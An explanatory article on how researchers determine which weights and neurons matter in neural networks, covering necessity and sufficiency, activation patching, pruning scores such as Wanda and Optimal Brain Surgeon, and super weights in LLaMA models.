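# Identifying Which Parameters and Neurons Matter for a Neural Network's Outputs

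## What it means for a weight or a neuron to matter

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a formula that measures how far off the network's predictions are. After training, the network uses the same weights on every input. Its internal units, called neurons, take values called activations, which depend on the input. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero.

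For a language model, the loss on one token (a word or piece of a word) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers average this loss over a long text and often report the exponential of that average, called the perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity are easy to confuse, and the same change is a different percentage on each scale. If a model's loss rises by 2.9%, from 2.0 to about 2.06, its perplexity rises by about 6%, from about 7.4 to about 7.8.

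People want to know which weights and neurons an output depends on for several reasons. Some want to delete the ones that do nothing, so that they can run a smaller, cheaper model. Others want to correct one fact without changing the rest of the model, and need to know where to make the change. Some researchers just want an explanation. Others want to check a model for behaviour that its outputs do not reveal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to make them forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods it tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

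What it means for a part to matter differs between these purposes. Someone compressing a model needs to find parts that can be removed. An auditor cares about a part that produces an unwanted behaviour, even if a duplicate would take over once that part was removed.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, a vector, and then passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. This running total, one vector per token position, is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write one layer as:

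h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, Attn is a set of attention heads and MLP is a block of neurons. Because every layer only adds to the stream, the final vector equals the starting one plus the outputs of all the heads and blocks. A last matrix converts this vector into a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It makes sense to ask how much one part contributed to this sum, but the answer isn't simple because each part also feeds later ones, so removing an early head changes their inputs.

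An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors of the positions it can draw on, and adds to the residual stream a mixture of their value vectors, weighted by how well query and key match. An MLP block (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) gives the gated form that many recent models use, which with the matrices suitably oriented is:

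MLP(x) = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The matrices W_gate and W_up each map the vector x to a longer one, σ is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies the two results entry by entry. The neurons are the entries of this product. W_down, the down-projection, maps the product back to the width of the residual stream. As Shone and Dunlap put it, a neuron adds to the residual stream its activation times a fixed vector, its column of W_down. The input affects only the size and sign of the activation.

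A neuron is therefore a much larger unit than a weight. In a model with a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, each neuron has 4,096 weights in each of the three matrices, or 12,288 in all.

### Four claims about a part

The claim that a neuron "is responsible for" an output could mean any of four things. The neuron's activation might predict the output. The neuron might be necessary, so that removing it destroys the behaviour, or sufficient, so that the behaviour survives the removal of everything else. Or the neuron might learn to produce the output if it were trained without the rest of the network. Each of these can be true without the others, even in a network with three neurons.

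Let the input x be 0 or 1, and let neurons A, B and C each copy it. The output is 1 if A + B + 0·C reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With the threshold at 0.5 one active neuron out of A and B is enough, which makes an OR network. With the threshold at 1.5 it takes both, which makes an AND network. C has an outgoing weight of zero in either case. To remove a neuron, set it to 0. When the input is 1, the outputs are these:

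| What stays in the network | OR output | AND output |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 |
| B and C (A removed) | 1 | 0 |
| A and B (C removed) | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| C only | 0 | 0 |

Every entry is 0 when the input is 0, so a 1 in the table means the network still works. By symmetry, A and B are each sufficient but not necessary in the OR network, and necessary but not sufficient in the AND network. C equals the output on every input and so predicts it perfectly, but has no effect on it.

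The two networks compute the same function, and all three neurons take the same values in both, so observing the activations can't distinguish OR from AND, or A from C. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this logical gap in real models, using the example of refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request. If a probe (a classifier trained on a layer's activations) predicts refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier may drive both the activations and the refusal. An intervention supports a stronger claim, that the edit changes a chosen measure over a chosen set of prompts.

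Trainability is also distinct from the other senses of mattering. If we keep only A in the AND network, the output is always 0, but if training then raises A's outgoing weight from 1 to 2, A can produce the output alone. So could C, if training could raise its weight from 0 to 2. We can't infer what the existing network does with C from the fact that C can be trained to produce the output.

Researchers mostly test the middle two claims by activation patching, which means saving some activations from a run on one prompt and inserting them into a run on another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a part is necessary if inserting its activations from a corrupted prompt lowers performance, and sufficient if inserting its clean activations into a corrupted run restores performance. Null results can mislead, however. In *How to use and interpret activation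 patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show that corrupting one part at a time reveals both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, while restoring one part at a time does the reverse. A search that makes its changes cumulatively can also mislead. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a greedy search that restores an AND gate's inputs one after the other. Restoring A changes nothing, so the search marks A as unimportant but leaves it restored. Restoring B then brings the output back, so the search reports only B, though it would have reported only A if it had started with B.

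"Sufficient" is also used in this literature in a weaker sense, to mean that restoring a component's activation brings a behaviour back, even if the component couldn't produce it alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean activation in a run on random words is enough to bring "Prize" back, but that activation depends on the information the head copied. If everything except the neuron were set to zero, the neuron would have no "Nobel" to respond to. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model trained on proteins, used a stricter test, zeroing every component outside the proposed set and checking whether the behaviour remained.

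Real neurons seem to resemble the OR network in some cases and the AND network in others. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had shown that removing 18 neurons from the model Qwen3-32B changes its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested how many neurons in such a group are needed to change the answer, using groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models. The questions had two steps (film to hero, hero to villain), and Yavuz overwrote the chosen neurons with the activations they take on a question about the first step only. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting random neurons never did. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of every group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had 4, 7 or 8 neurons, depending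 on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each flipped the answer. In the other 11, any two subsets that flipped it shared at least one neuron, though the test doesn't rule out that neurons outside the chosen 12 could also have flipped it.

### Relative to what

Whether a neuron is necessary in a given network can depend on the value that replaces it. In the toy example, removing a neuron meant setting it to 0. Fixing it at 1 instead swaps the results. With B fixed at 1, the AND network still gives the right output for both inputs, so B is no longer necessary there. The OR network now outputs 1 for every input, so B becomes necessary in that network.

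Yavuz found that zeroing 12 neurons in a small model cut its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions did almost nothing, because those values hardly vary between such questions. These neurons matter to the model's ability to answer in that format, but there is no sign that they help it choose "Paris" over "Stockholm". A neuron's importance therefore depends on which inputs are compared. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel's country and one about Joe Biden's will find the parts of the model that handle the person, but will miss any part that registers that the answer is a country, because this is true of both prompts.

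Whether a weight or neuron matters also depends on how the output is measured. Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, so removing a neuron that the model needs only for the names of rare minerals might not raise it visibly. For a single question, researchers tend to use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. This equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. The measure is sensitive, and it excludes anything that raises or lowers both logits equally, which is usually desirable. It also excludes every other token, so it can stay high even when the model switches to a third answer.

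How many neurons matter also depends on how they are counted. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. They zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. The set of weak neurons is different for every token, so this result does not mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest model of the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The claim that larger models depend on fewer neurons is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies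 whether it refers to the share or the number.

Researchers usually use the Jaccard index to measure how well two lists of important parts agree, whether the lists come from two methods or two sets of prompts. The index is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 neurons with 50 in common have an index of 50/150, or one third, which is lower than the one half many readers might expect. Two random lists of 100 from a pool of 10,000 would share about one neuron, for an index near 0.005.

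### Neurons with several roles, and features without a neuron of their own

All of this assumes that a neuron is a sensible unit to study, which many researchers doubted for much of the past decade. The best-known reason for doubt is a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This is called polysemanticity. Barez and colleagues define a neuron as polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour on both. Removing such a neuron to study how the model handles cats would also change how it handles cars.

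The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. For example, two neurons, horizontal and vertical, can represent three features with the directions P = (1, 0), Q = (−½, √3/2) and R = (−½, −√3/2), spaced 120 degrees apart. Projecting the activations onto P's direction and setting negative results to zero gives the value of P. P alone gives 1, and Q or R alone gives −½, which becomes 0. This works as long as the features rarely occur together, because P and Q at once would give only ½. The horizontal neuron responds to all three features. Removing the vertical neuron leaves P unchanged but turns both Q and R into (−½, 0), so later layers can't distinguish them.

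Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes of polysemanticity. In the simplest example, two neurons represent two features whose directions are at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata challenged a view he had helped to establish, that many neurons mix unrelated things. He argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic cases, and that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things began by detecting one thing and expanded from there. For example, a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative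 sides of a neuron's activation) have one main function. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as one thing. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

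Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both in text about the biblical evangelist John and in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. It adds "John" in both cases, so its output explains its role better than its inputs do. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That makes neurons easier to interpret, but it does not make any single one necessary. To get a model to state a fact wrongly, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact.

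## Scoring weights by their size and by the slope and curvature of the loss

The direct way to find out whether a network needs a weight is to set it to zero and measure the loss again. A model with seven billion weights would require seven billion measurements, so researchers usually estimate the effect instead. They score every weight and set the lowest-scoring ones to zero. This procedure is called pruning, and the share of weights set to zero is called the sparsity.

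Most of the scores in use approximate the same formula. Suppose training has finished and we change each weight w_k by an amount δ_k. The loss L then changes by about

ΔL ≈ Σ_k g_k δ_k + ½ Σ_j Σ_k h_jk δ_j δ_k

Here g_k is the gradient entry for weight k, the slope of the loss along that weight. The h_jk are entries of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A diagonal entry h_kk is the curvature of the loss along weight k alone. An off-diagonal entry h_jk measures how much the effect of changing weight j depends on the change in weight k. Removing weight k means setting δ_k = −w_k. In general the formula is accurate only for small changes, so it is least reliable for removing large weights.

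### Magnitude

The simplest score is the weight's absolute value, |w_k|. It needs no data and ignores slope and curvature. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, point out that ranking by magnitude assumes an isotropic Hessian, meaning the loss curves equally in every direction. When it doesn't, the ranking can be badly wrong. If a weight of 0.1 has curvature 100 and a weight of 1 has curvature 0.1, removing the small one raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, while removing the large one raises it by only 0.05.

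The size of a weight is also partly arbitrary. In the gated MLP block described earlier, we can multiply a neuron's row of W_up by 10 and divide its column of W_down by 10 without changing any output. This moves thousands of weights up or down the magnitude ranking. Scoring each weight by its product with its gradient avoids this problem, because when a weight grows by some factor, its gradient shrinks by the same factor.

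### Weight times gradient

If we keep only the first term of the formula, we estimate that removing weight k changes the loss by about −g_k w_k. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) uses the square of this estimate, (g_k w_k)², as the score, a method researchers call Taylor pruning. The method assumes that the loss is nearly linear between the weight's current value and zero, and that each weight's effect is independent of the other weights.

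Training stops near a minimum of the loss, where the average gradient is close to zero, so averaging the product of weight and gradient over batches of data would give every weight a score near zero. Squaring the product, or taking its absolute value, before averaging avoids this. If a weight's gradient is +3 on one batch and −3 on the next, the mean is 0 but the mean absolute value is 3. The score then measures how sensitive the loss on individual batches is to the weight. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) compared taking the absolute value before and after averaging while pruning the language model LLaMA-3.2-3B to 90% sparsity in steps. Multiplying each weight by its mean absolute gradient gave a perplexity of 36.0. Taking the absolute value after averaging gave 58.3, no better than the 58.0 from scoring weights by magnitude alone.

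To check their estimates, Molchanov and colleagues took networks trained to classify photographs, set each filter (the counterpart of a neuron in an image network) to zero in turn, and recorded the change in loss. In ResNet-101, the rank correlation with the measured change was 0.965 for the Taylor score and 0.587 for magnitude. In DenseNet-201, the correlations were 0.932 and 0.300. These results are for whole filters and use the best version of the method, which scores a multiplier on each filter's output. Adding up the scores of a filter's separate weights instead gave a correlation of 0.874 in ResNet-101. The scores become outdated as pruning proceeds, so Molchanov and colleagues recomputed them after every step.

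*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) applies the same product before training. It attaches a switch c_k = 1 to each weight and takes the derivative of the loss with respect to the switch, which equals g_k w_k. The score is the absolute value of this derivative divided by the sum of the absolute values over all weights, and it can be computed from one batch of about 100 examples. The method ignores the sign because a connection that currently raises the loss may still be useful once training has changed its weight. SNIP uses the score to choose which connections to train, assuming that a connection's influence at random initial weights predicts its usefulness after training. Later studies of pruning before training tested this assumption.

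### Curvature, and letting the other weights readjust

In 1989, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, took the opposite course and kept only the second term. They made three assumptions: that training has reached a minimum, so the slope is zero; that the loss is nearly quadratic; and that the Hessian is diagonal, so the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of the separate costs. The score is then

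s_k = ½ h_kk w_k²

The diagonal assumption was partly a necessity. Their network for reading handwritten digits had about 2,600 adjustable weights, so its full Hessian had millions of entries. Computing only the diagonal takes about as much computation as the gradient. The summed scores of the deleted weights predicted the real loss well until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30%. Beyond that, the real loss was higher than predicted. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the weights with almost no drop in performance.

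Hassibi and Stork dropped the diagonal assumption three years later. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, considers what deleting a weight would cost if all the other weights could move to compensate. Minimising the quadratic formula under the condition that weight k ends at zero gives

s_k = w_k² / (2 [H⁻¹]_kk)

where [H⁻¹]_kk is a diagonal entry of the inverse of the Hessian. The same calculation gives the best change to the other weights, δ = −(w_k / [H⁻¹]_kk) H⁻¹e_k, where e_k is a vector with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. This still assumes a minimum and a quadratic loss.

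An example with two weights shows the difference. A linear neuron has two inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. With squared error as the loss, the Hessian is [[2, 1.8], [1.8, 2]]. Training ends at the weights (1, 1.2).

| What we remove | Optimal Brain Damage | Optimal Brain Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 1 | 0.19 |
| Second weight | 1.44 | 0.27 |

Both columns are correct because the loss here is exactly quadratic. The first column gives the rise in loss if the remaining weight stays fixed, and the second gives the rise if that weight is readjusted. When we remove the first weight and readjust the second, the second increases from 1.2 to 2.1. The two inputs are so similar that this increase can make up for most of the first weight's contribution to the output.

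Removing both weights raises the loss by ½(2 × 1² + 2 × 1.2² + 2 × 1.8 × 1 × 1.2) = 4.6. The damage scores add up to only 2.44, and the surgeon scores to less than 0.5. The damage scores fall short by 2.16, which is the interaction term h₁₂w₁w₂ that a diagonal Hessian leaves out. This is a graded version of the OR network, since each weight is nearly dispensable as long as the other remains. After we delete the first and let the second readjust, deleting the second raises the loss by 4.41 instead of 0.27. The sums can also be too high. If the correlation were −0.9, removing both weights would raise the loss by only 0.28, less than removing either one without readjustment.

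Hassibi and Stork found strongly non-diagonal Hessians in every problem they investigated. One problem was XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each selected a different weight to delete from a trained nine-weight network. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon still computed XOR, and retraining could not fix the other two.

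Something similar seems to happen in language models. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed MLP neurons from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights by replacing their activations with averages. For each of 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra compared the effect of removing the whole group with the sum of the effects of removing each neuron alone. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, which would mean that removing the neurons improves the model's predictions, but removing the whole group made them worse in 90% of cases. Each single-neuron effect was small enough that rounding error could account for it, so some of this disagreement may come from the measurement.

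### Weight times input

A full Hessian is out of reach for a large model, since seven billion weights would give about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Current methods replace the model's loss with a more local target: they try to keep each layer's output close to what it was. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced the best-known score of this kind, Wanda:

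S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

Wanda scores the weight W_ij from input j to output i as |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖, where ‖X_j‖ is the norm of input j, the square root of the sum of its squared values over a sample of text. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5 and 2, whose inputs have norms 10 and 1. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight because it is smaller, but Wanda removes the second because its score is 2 and the first weight's is 5. Such cases arise in practice because language models have a few inputs about 100 times larger than the rest.

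Sun and colleagues show that Wanda is Optimal Brain Damage applied to one layer. If the loss is the squared change in the layer's output, the curvature for W_ij is proportional to ‖X_j‖², and Optimal Brain Damage's score is the square of Wanda's. Wanda therefore relies on the same diagonal assumption, which here means that the inputs are uncorrelated. SparseGPT, a slightly earlier method, is likewise Optimal Brain Surgeon applied to one layer. It uses the correlations between inputs and readjusts the remaining weights.

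An input's norm doesn't show whether the input varies. An input that is 10 on one token in 10,000 and zero otherwise has the same norm as one fixed at 0.1, although only the first carries any information. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by replacing the norm of the input with the norm of its differences between pairs of tokens, so a constant input scores zero. The method uses this score in the parts of the MLP where some neurons give very different outputs for similar inputs, and it improved on Wanda across the Llama 2 and 3.1 models tested.

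A smaller error in a layer's output doesn't always give a better model. *QK-Wanda* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) scores query and key weights together, because attention multiplies queries by keys. Across 15 models at 50% sparsity, this reduced the error in reconstructing the query-key products by an average of 60% compared with Wanda, but the benefit to the whole model varied.

### Are the largest weights the ones that matter?

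Chen, Yin and colleagues tested the assumption behind magnitude pruning in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (July 2026). By "neuron" they mean a single weight. They ranked the weights of trained image classifiers by absolute value, then set each weight to zero individually and ranked the weights again by how much accuracy on test images fell. They measured overlap as the share of weights in the top tenth of one ranking that were also in the top tenth of the other. Two unrelated rankings would have an overlap of 10%.

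The overlap between the largest weights and the individually important ones was just over 25% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 42% for a small network trained on charts of futures prices. An overlap of 25% corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.14, compared with 0.05 by chance. So large weights are more likely than others to be individually important, but most individually important weights are not among the largest.

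Measurement noise probably lowers these figures. The test sets for the photographs had 6,000 images, and removing one weight from a large network will often change none of the predictions, so many weights must have tied or nearly tied. Chen and colleagues consider the ranking most reliable for small networks. The results for the lower tenths also don't match the paper's formula, whose values would have to average 100% over the ten intervals. The published values for the futures charts average 13%. This doesn't affect the main result, because the formula reduces to the simple share for the top tenth.

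As a group, the large weights matter. When Chen and colleagues added the same small amount to every weight in the largest tenth of a ResNet-18, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 45 percentage points, compared with 15 for the next tenth and 6 for a random tenth. They also set each tenth to zero, froze it there and retrained the rest for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The two larger networks recovered from losing any tenth except the top one, which left them at about chance level on CIFAR-10. When the researchers divided the top tenth further, the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1% of weights. They give no estimates of variance, and they acknowledge that freezing so many large weights may simply leave too little capacity. The effect is more extreme in language models, where removing certain single weights breaks the model.

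### Comparing the scores on language models

The choice of score makes little difference at low sparsity but a large difference at high sparsity. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) used Wanda to remove 20% of a reasoning model's weights and had GPT-4o grade the model's reasoning on competition mathematics. The pruned model scored slightly higher than the original, 2.63 against 2.50 with a short limit on reasoning and 2.30 against 2.23 with a longer one. Kong and colleagues removed half of Llama 2 7B's weights and measured a perplexity of 14.9 for magnitude, 6.3 for Wanda and 6.1 for SparseGPT. At 70% sparsity, the perplexities were about 52,000, 60 and 16. Magnitude pruning therefore left the model worse than guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

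Perplexity can make two methods look closer than they are. *SpenseGPT* (2026) used SparseGPT and Wanda to remove half of the MLP weights from Qwen3-32B, then tested both pruned models on mathematics, science questions, instruction following and programming. The SparseGPT model averaged 60.3 and the Wanda model 19.0. On the mathematics competition AIME, they scored 68.9 and 6.7. Mishra found a related problem when pruning whole attention heads from a model with seven billion weights. The version with the lower loss on reasoning text answered about 20 percentage points fewer problems correctly, although with three repetitions the uncertainty around that gap was large.

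SparseGPT has an advantage that isn't due to its choice of weights, since it also adjusts the ones it keeps. Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, separated the two by giving every method the same adjustment. They removed two of every four consecutive weights, then trained each transformer layer in turn to reproduce the outputs of the original layer, using 256 samples of text. The perplexities for three models of the Qwen-2.5 family were:

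| Model size and stage | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before adjustment | 21,018 | 65.9 | 28.2 |
| 0.5B, after | 31.4 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| 7B, before | 5,975 | 16.0 | 13.0 |
| 7B, after | 10.2 | 9.6 | 9.7 |
| 72B, before | 226 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| 72B, after | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 |

In the largest model, a brief adjustment took magnitude from useless to as good as Wanda. A gap remained in Llama 2 7B, where magnitude still had a perplexity of 10.1 after adjustment, against 7.0 for the other two. But the general pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good score finds the particular weights a large model needs. Magnitude and Wanda must have kept substantially different sets of weights, because their results before adjustment were so far apart, yet after adjustment either set was adequate.

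### From dispensable weights to important ones

When a pruned model performs as well as the original, the discarded weights were dispensable as a set, at that sparsity and on the tests used. This shows that the kept weights are sufficient for that performance, but not that they are necessary. In the two-weight example, Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes the first weight because the estimated increase in loss is 0.19, compared with 0.27 for the second, but we could have deleted the second instead with almost the same increase in loss.

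Readjustment weakens the inference further. The surviving weight in that example ends at 2.1 because it takes over what two weights did together before. Someone studying the pruned neuron would find that one input determines the output, which was not true of the original neuron. Wanda avoids this problem by leaving the surviving weights unchanged. However, it compares weights only within each output and removes the same share from every output, because Sun and colleagues found that this works better for language models. A neuron that does nothing therefore keeps the same share of its incoming weights as one the model relies on.

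The kept weights retain something useful from training. *Small LLMs* (2026) compared small models trained from scratch with models that were pruned by half or more and then retrained. When training from scratch used the same number of tokens as retraining, every pruning method did better than training from scratch. When the scratch models had the same total token budget as the pruned models, methods that remove individual weights kept their advantage, but methods that remove larger structures lost it. These results are evidence about the weights' value as a starting point, but they don't identify what any of the weights compute.

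*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested more directly what survives inside a pruned model. It pruned three small language models by magnitude and with Wanda, and used sparse autoencoders to compare the models before and after. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to express a layer's activations as combinations of a few features. The features that survived pruning were no more causally important than the ones it destroyed.

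Pruning has occasionally made a network possible to interpret. Hassibi and Stork reduced a network for a small logic puzzle from 58 weights to 14 with no loss of accuracy, and argued that one could recover the puzzle's logical rules from those 14. That depended on having so few weights left. Removing half the weights of a seven-billion-weight model leaves 3.5 billion, and doesn't show which of them work together or what they do together.

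## Single weights whose removal breaks a language model

Pruning can remove half of a language model's weights with little harm, but a few weights matter so much that changing just one of them makes a model with billions of weights produce gibberish.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found an early case while searching for the weights behind language ability. In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, they trained the LLaMA-2 models further on six languages and looked for weights that hardly changed in any of them. Perturbing the 3% that changed least raised perplexity into the thousands or higher in all 30 languages tested, while perturbing a random 3% raised it much less. In LLaMA-2-13B, entries 2100 and 4743 of the 5,120 in the residual stream stood out.

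Zhao and colleagues then changed single weights in the rescaling step that the layer formula above leaves out. This step, RMSNorm, divides the residual vector x by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned weight:

n_j = w_j x_j / RMS(x)

Resetting the weight for entry 2100 in the second layer to 1, its value before training, raised perplexity from 5.865 to 83,224. Multiplying the weight by 10 instead raised it to 4,363, and multiplying by 4 raised it to 258. With the fourfold weight, the model continued "Fudan University is located in" with strings like "tet tet at tete". Resetting the weight for the same entry in the first layer, or for entries 2800 and 4200 in the second, made almost no difference.

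None of these changes removes the weight. The damage grew with the size of the amplification, so the reset was probably the largest of the three, which would put the trained weight below 0.1. The experiment shows that the model breaks when this weight is too large, but not that the model depends on it. Zhao and colleagues took the result as evidence of a region for language. Later work on the same two entries suggests a different explanation.

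### Massive activations and super weights

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few values in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. They call a value a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA-2-7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. In LLaMA-2-13B, massive activations occur only at the first token, and only in entries 2100 and 4743.

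Setting these two values to zero in the layer where they first appear raised LLaMA-2-13B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729. Replacing them with their averages over 100 other texts left the perplexity at 4.88. The values therefore act like constants that the model depends on but that carry no information about the text.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced the extreme values back to individual weights, which they named super weights. The one in Llama-7B is in the third layer's down-projection, where it connects neuron 7003 to entry 3968 of the residual stream. Accuracy here is the average over seven tests:

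| Change to Llama-7B | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 69.2 | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, extreme value restored | 50.1 | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight. What distinguishes a super weight is the activation it multiplies. For token i, the down-projection computes entry j of its output as

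Y_ij = Σ_k X_ik W_jk

where X_ik is the activation of neuron k. If one activation and its weight are both far larger than the others, their product dominates the sum, and Y_ij ≈ X_ik W_jk. To find a super weight, Yu and colleagues therefore run the model once on a single prompt and look for a layer where both the input and the output of the down-projection contain a spike. The position of the input spike gives k, and the position of the output spike gives j. They set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the large spikes are gone. Most models they examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six.

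Restoring the extreme value recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy (last row of the table), so its loss explains only part of the damage. One likely reason is that the super weight also multiplies neuron 7003's activation at all the other tokens, and the restoration did not replace those contributions. The true recovery may be smaller than 42%, because two of the seven restored scores look like a copying error. They equal the original model's scores to the second decimal, while the other five remain well below.

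### How one weight comes to affect every later layer

Several studies describe the same place in LLaMA-2-7B, which makes it possible to follow the mechanism from start to finish.

It begins with the first token, which can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) that this map steers almost any token towards the same direction. When they placed each token in the vocabulary first in turn, 99.65% developed massive activations.

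The second layer's MLP block then amplifies the result. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that entry 310 of the block's input controls the amplification. Suppose this entry has a large value x, and a neuron gives it a positive weight a in W_gate and a weight b in W_up. The neuron's activation is then roughly abx², so doubling x quadruples it. In LLaMA-2-7B, neurons 7890 and 10411 dominate the block's output when x is large. The model's super weight connects neuron 7890 to entry 2533 of the residual stream, one of the two entries where massive activations occur.

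Later layers typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to this entry, so the extreme value persists. It affects the model mainly through RMSNorm. LLaMA-2-7B's residual stream has 4,096 entries, and the two massive ones at the first token average about 2,557 and −1,507, which makes the root mean square about 46. Before applying its learned weights, RMSNorm divides every entry by 46, turning the two massive entries into about 55 and −33, and a typical entry of 0.2 into 0.004. Later layers therefore receive nearly the same vector whatever the first word was.

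Attention heads use this constant vector. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no position holds useful information. Because the first token's key is nearly the same in every text, a head can learn queries that match it by default, so that attention goes there when it isn't needed elsewhere. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the massive activations by writing values of the opposite sign.

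Mao and colleagues tested the trigger in a smaller model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, where the controlling entry is number 894. When they fed random numbers into the MLP block, moving the largest number to entry 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to either of two other entries did not. They then ran real sentences and overwrote entry 894 at the first token. When the entry has its normal value of about 8.8, the first token receives 89% of the attention in the next layer. This share stayed near 89% for all values down to −2.5, including zero, so setting the entry to zero does not remove the attention sink. At −7.5 or below, the share fell to about 46%.

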